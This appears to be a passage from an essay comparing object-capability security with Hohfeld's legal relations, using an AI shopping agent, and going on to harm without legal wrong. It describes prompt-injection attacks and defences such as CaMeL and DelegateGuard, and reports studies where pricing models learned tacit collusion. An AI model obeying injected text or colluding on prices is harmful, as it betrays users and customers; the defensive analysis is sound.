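In *Paradigm Regained*, the computer scientist Mark Miller and his coauthor Shapiro call what a program can do directly its "permission" and everything it can bring about its "authority". In their example, Alice can read a password file and Bob can't, but Alice sends Bob copies. Bob then has authority to read the file but not permission. Similarly, if Ben's assistant deletes an entry whenever Ada's agent reports a sale, Ada's agent has authority to delete that entry even without a reference to the record. *Permission and Authority Revisited*, by Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues (2016), proposes formal definitions of both terms.

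In Miller and Shapiro's model, programs can affect each other only by sending messages along references. A program can get a reference to an existing object only if it starts with one or receives one in a message. We can therefore use a map of the references to calculate a limit on what a program could ever affect. Effects outside this limit are reliably ruled out, while those within it are only possible. Narrowing down the possible effects requires knowing how the other programs behave, for example whether Ben's assistant checks reports before acting on them.

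Miller and Shapiro compare two commands that can copy a file to show how to reduce a program's authority. "cp" receives the *names* of two files, so it must be able to open any file the user could name. With "cat", the user's command interpreter opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access, although on ordinary systems it still has the user's full access. Similarly, Ada could give her agent a reference to one bicycle's repair status instead of a login to Ben's whole system.

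These terms do not have their legal meanings. A program that has stolen a reference has "permission" in Miller's sense, though its user may wrong the owner with every call. "Authority" includes effects that nobody authorized, so it is much wider than a legal agent's actual authority. "Capability" also causes confusion, especially now that people also use it for whatever an AI model can do. Habitat Chronicles (2017) warns readers not to let the word lead them "down the garden path".

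### A mint and its purses

*Capability-based Financial Instruments* (2000) presents capabilities as building blocks for contracts between parties who don't trust each other. Its electronic money program has become a standard example, which *The Need for Capability Policies* (Drossopoulou and Noble, 2013) reproduces and analyses. A *mint* creates *purses*, each with a balance. The mint also has a sealer, which locks things in boxes that only the matching unsealer can open. Each purse has a function that subtracts money from its balance, but the purse releases this function only in a sealed box.

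Suppose Ada wants to pay Ben $40, and both have purses from the same mint. In simplified form, a purse carries out a deposit like this:

```
deposit(amount, source):
    box      = sealed subtract function of source
    subtract = open box with unsealer
    subtract(amount)
    add amount to my balance
```

1. Ada creates an empty purse, moves $40 into it from her main purse, and sends Ben a reference to it. She doesn't send him her main purse, because he could empty it.
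2. Ben tells his own purse to deposit $40 from the purse he has received.
3. His purse gets the sealed box and opens it. If Ada had sent a fake purse, or one from a different mint, the box wouldn't open and the deposit would fail.
4. The function subtracts $40 from Ada's new purse. It accepts only amounts between zero and the purse's balance, so Ben can't overdraw it.
5. Ben's purse then adds $40 to its own balance.

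Dan can't move any of this money because he has no reference to either purse. Ben has a reference to Ada's new purse, but all he can get out of it directly is a sealed box. He can take the money only by depositing it in a purse from the same mint, which leaves the total unchanged. Only someone with the mint can change the total, and only by increasing it. Ben should also deposit the money in a purse he trusts, because he relies on that purse to report truthfully whether the deposit succeeded.

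Drossopoulou and Noble point out that the program doesn't state any of these policies, which follow from small details scattered through the code. In a version written in a form of Java, a single extra operation that returned a purse's mint would let untrusted programs print money, and a programmer might add one by mistake or on purpose. Writing "Dan has no power over Ben's purse" in Hohfeld's vocabulary is easy but doesn't protect the purse. The program does protect it, but Ben would have to read all the code to be sure.

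### Granting, limiting and revoking

Handing over a reference resembles conferring a power. If Ada gives her agent a reference to a purse, the agent can spend money that it could not spend before, and Ada can still spend it. Nobody can hand over a reference they don't have, just as a seller normally can't pass on a title they don't have. But the law has exceptions, and one of them let Ada's shop pass Ben's title to Cleo. Delegation also differs, because a legal agent needs a power to delegate before appointing someone else, whereas a program can normally send its reference to any other program it can reach.

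Ada can also hand over a weaker reference, which resembles limited authority. Agoric, a company that makes software for digital assets, provides a deposit-only version of its purses. Anyone with a reference to it can put money into the purse but can't take any out. A spending limit can work similarly. If Ada gives her agent a purse containing $300, the agent can't pay $400 from it, whatever Ben believes about the agent's authority. However, the purse limits only payments. If the agent can also send email, it might accept Ben's $400 offer and leave Ada with a debt that the purse can't cover.

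To keep a power of revocation, Ben can use a *forwarder*, a small program that passes messages on to his stock record. He gives Ada's agent a reference to the forwarder and keeps a second reference that lets him switch it off. Once he does, every copy of the agent's reference stops working. Miller and Shapiro report that earlier researchers claimed to have proved that capability systems couldn't support revocation. Those proofs considered only the system's basic rules and overlooked programs that users could write on top of them. Ben can also make the grant irrevocable by destroying the second reference, which gives Ada something like an immunity.

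Revocation is more complicated when several people have granted access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system in which access to a shared AI agent lasts as long as at least one independent chain of authorization is valid. This makes sense if the people who granted access have equal authority. But if Ben and one of his employees have both given Ada's agent access to the stock record, Ben probably expects his revocation to end the agent's access completely.

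According to Agoric's *ERTP Introduction*, a program without a reference to an object can't call its methods. If Dan has no reference to Ben's purse, Dan's position resembles a disability and Ben's resembles an immunity. But Ben's legal immunity doesn't depend on keeping his references secret. If Dan steals a reference to the purse and empties it, the money may still legally be Ben's, but the software processes Dan's deposit like any other. Withholding a reference also prevents only direct access, so Dan might still reach the purse through another program.

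### A valid sale that wrongs the owner

The analogy fails for the sale of Ben's ten bicycles, which made Cleo the owner but wronged Ben. Suppose a town stores bicycle titles in an object-capability system, and anyone with a reference to a title can transfer it. If Ada's shop has references to Ben's titles, the sale goes through and the system handles it like any permitted sale. If the shop has none, the sale fails, although the law would have made Cleo the owner. A reference combines ability with permission, so it can't represent one without the other. A programmer could write a rule that completes the sale and records a breach of duty, as eFLINT does, but the duty would be expressed in that rule, since the reference would still express only access.

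A reference also has no counterparty. It connects a program to an object and looks the same whether the object is Ben's or Ada's. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends keeping a record of every handoff, from the person or institution that granted authority to whoever carries out the task. The record would help Ben trace an altered entry to Ada, but it wouldn't identify everyone who might have a complaint, such as Ben's insurer, who never granted access to anything.

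A reference doesn't create a duty either. Ada's agent may have a reference for marking Ben's bicycles as repaired, but it breaks no rule of the system by never using that reference. A basic reference also doesn't limit how much the agent uses it. *Scarce Objects* criticizes ordinary capabilities for this and proposes tickets, with limits on the resources used per call and per ticket, and on the number of tickets. Ben could give Ada's agent a hundred tickets a day for his price page. The agent then couldn't visit the page a hundred-and-first time that day, but this wouldn't settle whether the extra visit would have wronged him.

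A reference provides no remedy. If the agent falsely marks a bicycle as repaired and Ben sends it to a customer, Ben can switch off the forwarder, but that won't compensate him or the customer.

### Is prevention enough?

Supporters of capabilities could reply that Ben needs duties only because ordinary software allows people to breach them. If the software prevents anyone from overdrawing a purse, for example, nobody has to sue over an overdraft. Miller's website, ERights, describes capabilities as "bearer instruments for rights" and explains that a program enforces a contract's terms by running. *Distributed Electronic Rights in JavaScript* (Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh, 2013) likewise defines smart contracts as programs whose behaviour enforces the contract's terms.

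The reply is persuasive for acts of this kind. Withholding a reference from Ada's agent, like locking the repair room, protects Ben better than telling the agent about a duty.

But many wrongs don't involve an operation that software can simply refuse. An agent uses the same operation to report a repair whether or not the report is true, and an agent that controls a motorized stand can bend a frame with the command it uses to hold a bicycle. Withholding references can't make an agent deliver on time. Even in the mint example, whoever has the mint can create as much money as they like, and the program doesn't protect the other users from this. Those users need a promise from that person, and a claim if the promise is broken.

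To decide which references to withhold, Ben and Ada also have to know which acts would wrong Ben or exceed what he has agreed to. They can't learn this from the software, because it would work equally well if the agent had access to everything. Withholding references therefore makes some duties easier to enforce, but someone still has to specify them.

### CaMeL: capabilities as labels

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025), short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", uses capabilities to protect AI agents from prompt injection. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that divides the work between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, explains how the parts fit together. Suppose Ada tells her agent to send Ben's invoice to the address in his latest email:

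1. A privileged model reads Ada's request and writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address and sends the invoice.
2. A quarantined model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and extracts the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, for example, and only Ada and Ben's business may read the invoice.
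4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If an attacker has put a different address in the email, the recipient isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter blocks the message.

Dividing the work between two models prevents the email from adding a new step, such as deleting Ben's record. The email can still supply a false address for a step already in the program, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

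In CaMeL, a "capability" is a label attached to a piece of data. It restricts where the data may go, rather like "confidential" stamped on a letter. This differs from an object capability, which is a reference that lets a program use something.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools to carry out tasks while some of the data they read contains an attacker's instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performed comparably on the tasks. This is good evidence that CaMeL protects users from outsiders, but not that it protects Ben from Ada, because it trusts the user's request. If Ada tells her agent to falsify Ben's stock record, the privileged model can write a program that does so, and only a suitable policy would block it.

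CaMeLoT, a later extension of CaMeL, adds temporal logic, partly to deal with *liveness*, the property that something required eventually happens. A liveness property is closer to a duty to act than a reference is, but it doesn't by itself specify to whom the act is owed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL's design to groups of AI agents, where one agent can pass an attacker's text to another. According to the paper, CaMeL should reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code.

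*DelegateGuard* (2026) is closer to the original idea of a capability and reports some of the strongest results. An AI agent that delegates work passes on a capability tied to a purpose, and the recipient can narrow that capability but not widen it. Data can move only if an active chain of delegation authorizes the purpose, the data's labels, the operation and the destination. In tests against an adversary that adapted its attacks while staying within its granted authority, DelegateGuard blocked all coarse misuse. It also blocked all ten violations that fixed lists of allowed actions had let through. Detecting some of these depended on revocation or on distinguishing between uses of one tool. When prompt injection led two open models to propose actions that served the attacker, DelegateGuard blocked every such action while still allowing all the legitimate tasks to be completed.

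Ten violations are a small sample, and DelegateGuard's developers ran the tests. They also identify conditions under which narrowing capabilities is enough, and recommend additional checks on content that outsiders can see. The "purpose" is a label that comes with the delegation, not the agent's motive. An agent with the capability to update repair statuses could therefore enter a false status in Ben's record, since the purpose, operation and destination would all be correct.

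Narrowing also can't correct a first grant that was too wide. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that a language model may choose the scope of a delegation, while cryptography only prevents later recipients from expanding it. If Ada's agent starts with access to stock quantities that Ben's terms put off limits, it can give a second agent access to just one of them. This access is narrower, but Ben didn't agree to it either.

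## Harm that violates no claim

Ada's agent can put Ben out of business without access to any of his systems. It can read his public price page, as Ada has a privilege to do, and charge less until he closes. Ben loses his living, although nobody has sold his ten bicycles, altered his stock record or broken a promise to him.

This is a problem for the fourth premise, that an agent that respects everyone's legal positions leaves their holdings safe. The argument against it has five steps:

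1. Ada wrongs Ben only if she breaches a duty that she owes him.
2. She has a privilege toward him of lowering her prices, so she owes him no duty not to lower them.
3. Lowering her prices takes away his customers. This makes the act wrongful only if she also owes him a duty not to cause that loss, or not to cause it in that way.
4. In ordinary competition she owes him no such duty, because he has no claim that his customers keep coming.
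5. So she can take all his customers without wronging him.

A loss doesn't create a duty by itself. People are most likely to resist step 3 because such a large loss seems to need some justification, and perhaps it does. As Schlag notes, Lord Lindley also mistakenly inferred a duty from a loss in *Quinn v. Leathem*, when he treated economic interference with a trade as legal interference. Economic interference is everywhere in business, so a court needs a further rule to identify the wrongful kinds.

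A defender of the premise could reply that it concerns holdings, and that customers aren't one of Ben's holdings. This keeps the premise true as worded but does little else to defend it. Once Ben can't pay his rent, he will have to sell his bicycles and his website too. He will agree to each sale, and each will be valid. His legal positions protect him against people who take his holdings, but not against having to give them up.

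### A price war and a dry spring

Two English cases show how much harm one party can do to another without violating a claim. In the 1880s, shipowners formed an association to monopolize the tea trade from China to Europe and keep freight rates up. They gave a rebate to merchants who used only their ships. When the Mogul company sent ships to collect tea at Hankow, the association offered merchants there rates that the catalogue of National Museums Liverpool describes as loss-making, and Mogul sued.

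The Court of Appeal ruled against Mogul in *Mogul Steamship Company Limited v McGregor Gow and Co* (1889). Lord Bowen's list of what a trader may not do to a rival included fraud, intimidation, obstruction and intentionally getting people to violate the rival's contractual rights. The association had done none of these and had only pursued "to the bitter end a war of competition". It intended no harm beyond what came with wanting all the tea freight for itself. Lord Esher dissented because he thought the rate cuts went beyond any purpose of trade.

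The House of Lords also ruled against Mogul, in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co* (1891). But most of the judges thought the association's members couldn't have enforced their agreement against each other. In Hohfeld's terms, the members had a privilege toward Mogul of acting together, but no claims against one another to continue doing so. Calling the agreement "lawful" is therefore true of the members' relation to Mogul but misleading about their relations to one another.

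Lord Bowen's list would make a good set of rules for Ada's agent. The agent may sell bicycles at a loss, but it may not falsely tell customers that Ben's brakes are unsafe or persuade his supplier to break a contract with him. The agent could follow all of these rules and still put Ben out of business.

In the other case, the town of Bradford took its water from Many Wells, a spring that produced almost half a million gallons a day, according to *Private Property and Abuse of Rights in Victorian England* in the London Review of Books. Edward Pickles owned the land uphill, where the water collected underground. In 1892 he began digging a shaft and a tunnel that would drain the water before it reached the spring. He claimed that he wanted to extract minerals, but Bradford claimed that he wanted to make the town buy him out.

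In *Mayor of Bradford v Pickles* (1895), the House of Lords ruled for Pickles because Bradford had no claim that water seeping through Pickles's land continue to reach the spring. Lord Macnaghten was willing to assume that Pickles wanted money, and allowed that he might be "churlish, selfish, and grasping". But if damage is not otherwise a legal injury, a bad motive does not make it one.

Bradford had a special Act of Parliament that protected its spring, but the judges held that the Act covered only water that had already reached the spring. A similar distinction applies to Ben's customers. Ada's agent may attract a customer who is still deciding where to buy, but once the customer has a contract with Ben, Ada would wrong Ben by persuading the customer to break it.

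Pickles had something to sell even though he owned no more of the water than Bradford did. Schlag explains that someone with a privilege to do something unpleasant can charge others for not doing it, for example by agreeing not to open a competing business nearby. Ada has less to sell than Pickles. If she and Ben agreed that he would pay her $500 a month to stop undercutting him, they would probably violate competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree on prices.

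### How these losses entered the theory

Lawyers call a loss of this kind *damnum absque injuria*, or damage without legal wrong. Singer (1983), in *The Legal Rights Debate in Analytical Jurisprudence from Bentham to Hohfeld*, argues that legal theorists played it down for most of the nineteenth century. Jeremy Bentham, John Austin and John Stuart Mill described legal liberty mainly as freedom to do things that affect only oneself. On this view, liberty doesn't threaten anyone's security, because people may do as they like only if they hurt nobody. Damage without redress didn't fit, so these theorists treated it as a minor exception.

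In 1879 Edward Weeks published a book of the exceptions, drawn from every part of the law of torts. A landowner could put up a building that blocked his neighbour's light. A mill owner could make reasonable use of a stream and leave too little for the people downstream. A churchgoer had no legal remedy against another member who talked and sang loudly through the sermon. In 1894 Oliver Wendell Holmes added an example very close to the case of Ada and Ben. A man may open a shop in a village that can support only one, even if he expects and intends to ruin "a deserving widow" who already has a shop there.

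In 1902 the jurist John Salmond gave liberty a correlative, other people's exposure to harm when someone uses the liberty. He called this exposure "liability", and it became Hohfeld's no-claim. In Singer's account, the no-claim finally gave damage without legal wrong its own place in the scheme.

Singer concludes that, for Hohfeld, people have no security to the extent that others have freedom of action. This is true of legal security against the permitted act, but a no-claim doesn't imply that anybody loses anything. Ben has a no-claim when Ada's agent reads his price page, which does him no harm. He also has a no-claim when the agent undercuts him and he loses his shop as a result. Both relations look the same in Hohfeld's notation. His vocabulary lets us identify acts for which Ben would have no redress, but it has no term for how much those acts harm him.

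Salmond also thought that English law permits causing harm unless a specific rule forbids it. Lord Bowen started closer to the opposite view, that causing harm is wrongful unless there is an excuse. Casebriefs, a study aid for law students, states his rule as making intentional damage to someone's trade actionable if done "without just cause or excuse". Competition was such an excuse, so Mogul lost under either view. But the two views could give different results for a new kind of act. Suppose Ada's agent buys every brake cable in the region so that Ben can't do repairs. Under Lord Bowen's rule Ada has to justify this, while under Salmond's view Ben has to find a rule against it.

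### Harm and wrong

Harm and wrong can each occur without the other:

| | Ada wrongs Ben | Ada does not wrong Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is worse off | Her agent bends the frame of his bicycle. | Her agent undercuts his prices. |
| Ben is no worse off | Her agent looks through his private stock figures and uses nothing it finds. | Her agent reads his price page out of curiosity. |

In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished harm as a setback to someone's interests from harm as a wrong done to them. For the purposes of criminal law, he counted something as a harm only if it was both. By that definition, the agent harms Ben when it bends the frame, but not when it undercuts him. An instruction to "avoid harm" therefore permits act 4 if harm must be both a setback and a wrong, and forbids it if harm means any setback.

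In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein argues against the idea that harm is what matters. In his example, someone lets himself into your home while you are out, without damaging the lock. He spreads his own clean sheets over your bed, takes a nap, and leaves no trace. You are no worse off and may never find out. According to Ripstein, the intruder has still wronged you, because your home is yours to use and to let others use, and he made that decision for you.

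One reply is that the intruder's nap in your bed sets back your interest in controlling your home. The nap then counts as a harm, but only because we have already decided that the bed is yours to control, so the wrong explains the harm and not the reverse. Another reply is that everyone would be anxious about their homes if such naps were allowed. That is a good reason to have a rule against them, but it doesn't explain what this intruder did to you.

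Ripstein's intruder had to take elaborate precautions to avoid doing harm. An AI agent can intrude harmlessly with ease, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. It could read Ben's stock figures at night without using anything or causing any loss, but it would still wrong him, because his terms forbid this. Markovich's definition of a duty as a claim to compensation handles this case poorly, since there is no loss to compensate, though a court could award a token sum. Kramer's test handles it better, because people are *typically* worse off when strangers read their private records.

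Suppose Ada told her agent only to avoid harm, in the sense of setbacks. That instruction would not stop it from reading Ben's private figures. It might also sell a bicycle he wanted to keep, if it could get him a very good price. But it could hardly sell anything of Ada's, because some of her customers would otherwise have bought from Ben.

An agent told only to respect claims has the opposite faults. It leaves Ben's private figures alone but may ruin him. It also has no reason to help him. If it noticed that he had mistakenly priced a $400 bicycle at $40, it would normally have no duty to tell him, though most people would want a decent competitor to do so.

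### When the competitor is software

Holmes's new shopkeeper could ruin the widow without AI, but he had to rent a building, buy stock and stand behind a counter, which gave her some time to respond. Ada's agent can check Ben's prices every minute and undercut each of them by a dollar. A privilege that was tolerable when people used it slowly may do much more damage when software uses it all day.

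The research on pricing software only partly supports this worry. Brown and MacKay, in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), studied online sellers of allergy medicine, some of which changed their prices far more often than others. The fastest sellers charged less for the same products. In Brown and MacKay's model, though, the slower sellers have little reason to cut prices because they know the faster ones will immediately undercut them, so prices can settle above the normal competitive level. If Ben's shop is like the slower sellers, he may lose customers but stay open, and the customers will pay more.

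Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs compete in a simulated market (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). The programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and answered a price cut with a temporary price war. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported that language models also arrived at high prices, and that small changes in the wording of the models' instructions affected how high the prices were (*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024).

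In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that German petrol stations' profit margins rose after the stations adopted pricing software, but only where they had competitors. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. This is the most persuasive of these results, because it comes from an actual market and the pattern is what we would expect if the software weakened competition. However, the researchers had to infer from changes in how stations set prices which ones used the software.

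These studies are weak evidence that AI agents will destroy rivals by undercutting them, but better evidence that agents can harm customers without wronging them, by keeping prices high. If Ada's agent and Ben's each learn separately to do this, their customers pay more. US law against price-fixing doesn't apply, because it requires an agreement and there isn't one, and no customer has a claim to the price that stronger competition would have produced.

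Small lawful acts can also add up to a large loss. Schlag describes job applicants who put personal information online to impress employers. Once enough of them do it, everyone else has to follow or look as if they have something to hide. Each disclosure is within the applicant's privilege, so a person who would have preferred privacy has no claim against any of them. Each of Hohfeld's relations connects two parties, and if we check them one pair at a time, we will find no wrong, however large the total loss.

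*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (January 2025), applies this kind of reasoning to a whole society. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, that dependence weakens. A company can lawfully replace its staff with AI, and a company that refuses may lose to competitors that do so. People who lose their economic importance then have less political influence to change the rules. All of this could happen without anyone breaking the law or any AI system seizing power.

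Critics reply that people would still own property and vote, and could tax the AI economy and share the proceeds. People could also ask AI advisers to warn them before they lost too much influence. These objections are serious because a slow process gives people time to react. The paper answers that owning and voting may become less effective as governments depend less on their citizens. No experiment can settle this in advance, and the paper's forecast of a permanent loss of control is much more speculative than its account of the mechanism. But the mechanism alone is enough to cast doubt on the fourth premise, because every citizen could keep the legal power to vote while its practical effect shrank.

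### Four ways to respond

Legislators can create new claims. The association that beat Mogul would now violate UK competition law. US law already gives rivals some protection against predatory pricing, but in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993) the Supreme Court required proof that the price was below cost and that the seller was likely to recover its losses later. Ben would struggle to prove this about Ada's small shop, because a new rival could open as soon as she raised her prices. A California law effective January 2026 also prohibits using shared pricing algorithms as part of an agreement to restrain trade, but it wouldn't obviously cover two agents that learned separately to keep prices high.

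An advantage of new claims is that an agent can treat them like any other claim. But every claim for Ben is a duty for Ada, and a broad duty not to take his customers would keep prices high for everyone. Established businesses would also be the most likely to ask for such claims. And a legislature has to know about a kind of harm before it can forbid it.

Another approach, which lawyers call the doctrine of *abuse of rights*, limits privileges by motive. Bradford's lawyers tried it against Pickles. They quoted the Roman jurist Marcellus, who thought a landowner could divert water to improve his own field but not to harm his neighbour. They also quoted Lord Bowen's remark in *Mogul* that a trader cannot justify an act done merely to cause harm. The House of Lords rejected the argument, but other countries have accepted versions of it. Section 226 of the German Civil Code forbids exercising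 a right if the only possible purpose is to damage someone else.

A test of this kind would catch very little. Lord Macnaghten pointed out that Pickles had no spite against Bradford and was willing to sell it the water. An AI agent that sets prices to increase Ada's profits has no spite either. Ada might have some, and if she had written "keep cutting until Ben closes, whatever it costs us", a court would have unusually clear evidence of it. But an agent told only to increase long-run profits might choose the same prices and ruin Ben just the same.

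A better test would be whether the act would make business sense if it did Ben no harm. Lord Esher's dissent suggests a similar test, since he objected to rate cuts that went beyond any purpose of trade. Ada's agent could estimate whether a price would still be profitable if Ben stayed open, and refer the decision to her if it wouldn't. This would stop a deliberate campaign to ruin Ben, but a more efficient shop could still slowly drive him out of business.

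A designer could also give the agent a separate rule about harm. For this the agent needs a definition, and Beckers, Chockler and Halpern proposed one in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), partly with autonomous systems in mind. It uses a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations from which we can calculate what would have happened if someone had acted differently. It also assigns a number to how good each outcome is for the person affected (its utility, u), and sets a default level, d. In outline, doing x harms Ben if it leads to outcome o and two conditions hold:

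1. The outcome is worse for him than the default: u(o) < d.
2. There is an alternative act x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

Suppose Ben earned $3,000 a month before Ada's agent started undercutting him, now earns $500, and would still be earning $3,000 if the agent had left its prices alone. For simplicity, let his utility be his income. The second condition holds, but the first depends on the default. The agent has harmed him if the default is his previous income, but not if it is whatever his shop can earn in open competition and that is $500.

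The definition needs a default because without one, Ada would harm Ben whenever she could have given him a present and didn't. The definition makes the choice of default explicit but leaves it open, and choosing one means deciding how much Ben is entitled to expect, which is very close to deciding what claims he should have.

The agent would also have to predict Ben's income, and it might need the private figures that it has a duty not to read. Harm that accumulates across many agents is even harder to handle. If a thousand agents undercut Ben and any 900 would have been enough to ruin him, he would have closed even if Ada's agent had held back. Simply comparing the outcomes with and without each agent would therefore suggest that no single agent harmed him. Halpern's theory of causation can treat many agents together as the cause, but a rule for one agent also has to specify what that agent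 must do given its share in the harm.

The rule could not forbid all harm either, or Ada would have to close her own shop. Holmes thought that courts had to compare the gain from allowing an act with the loss it inflicts. He remarked that the old maxim against using your property to injure others offers only "a benevolent yearning". A workable rule for Ada's agent would be to stop and ask her before doing anything likely to cost one identifiable person a large part of their income. This takes little effort, and it covers harms that no legislature has thought of. It gives Ben no claim, though, because Ada can change the rule. The agent would also still need its rules about claims, because a rule about lost income alone would not stop it from reading Ben's private figures.

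The last option is to accept that some harm violates no claim. Ben's customers get cheaper bicycles, and Ben once had the same freedom to take customers from older shops. He might never have opened if the law had protected them from him. He is also free to undercut Ada if he can afford to. Accepting the harm seems right for ordinary competition between two shops, and Ada needn't tell her agent to charge more out of kindness.

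Accepting such harm is less attractive when only one side can use the freedom effectively. Ben's privilege of undercutting Ada is of little use to him if he changes his prices on Saturdays and her agent changes them every minute. A society can still help him without making competition wrongful, for example by paying him benefits while he looks for other work. He would then have a claim against the state, and Ada would keep her privilege. Benefits are also the most practical response to losses caused by thousands of agents at once, because Ben wouldn't have to show which of them was responsible.
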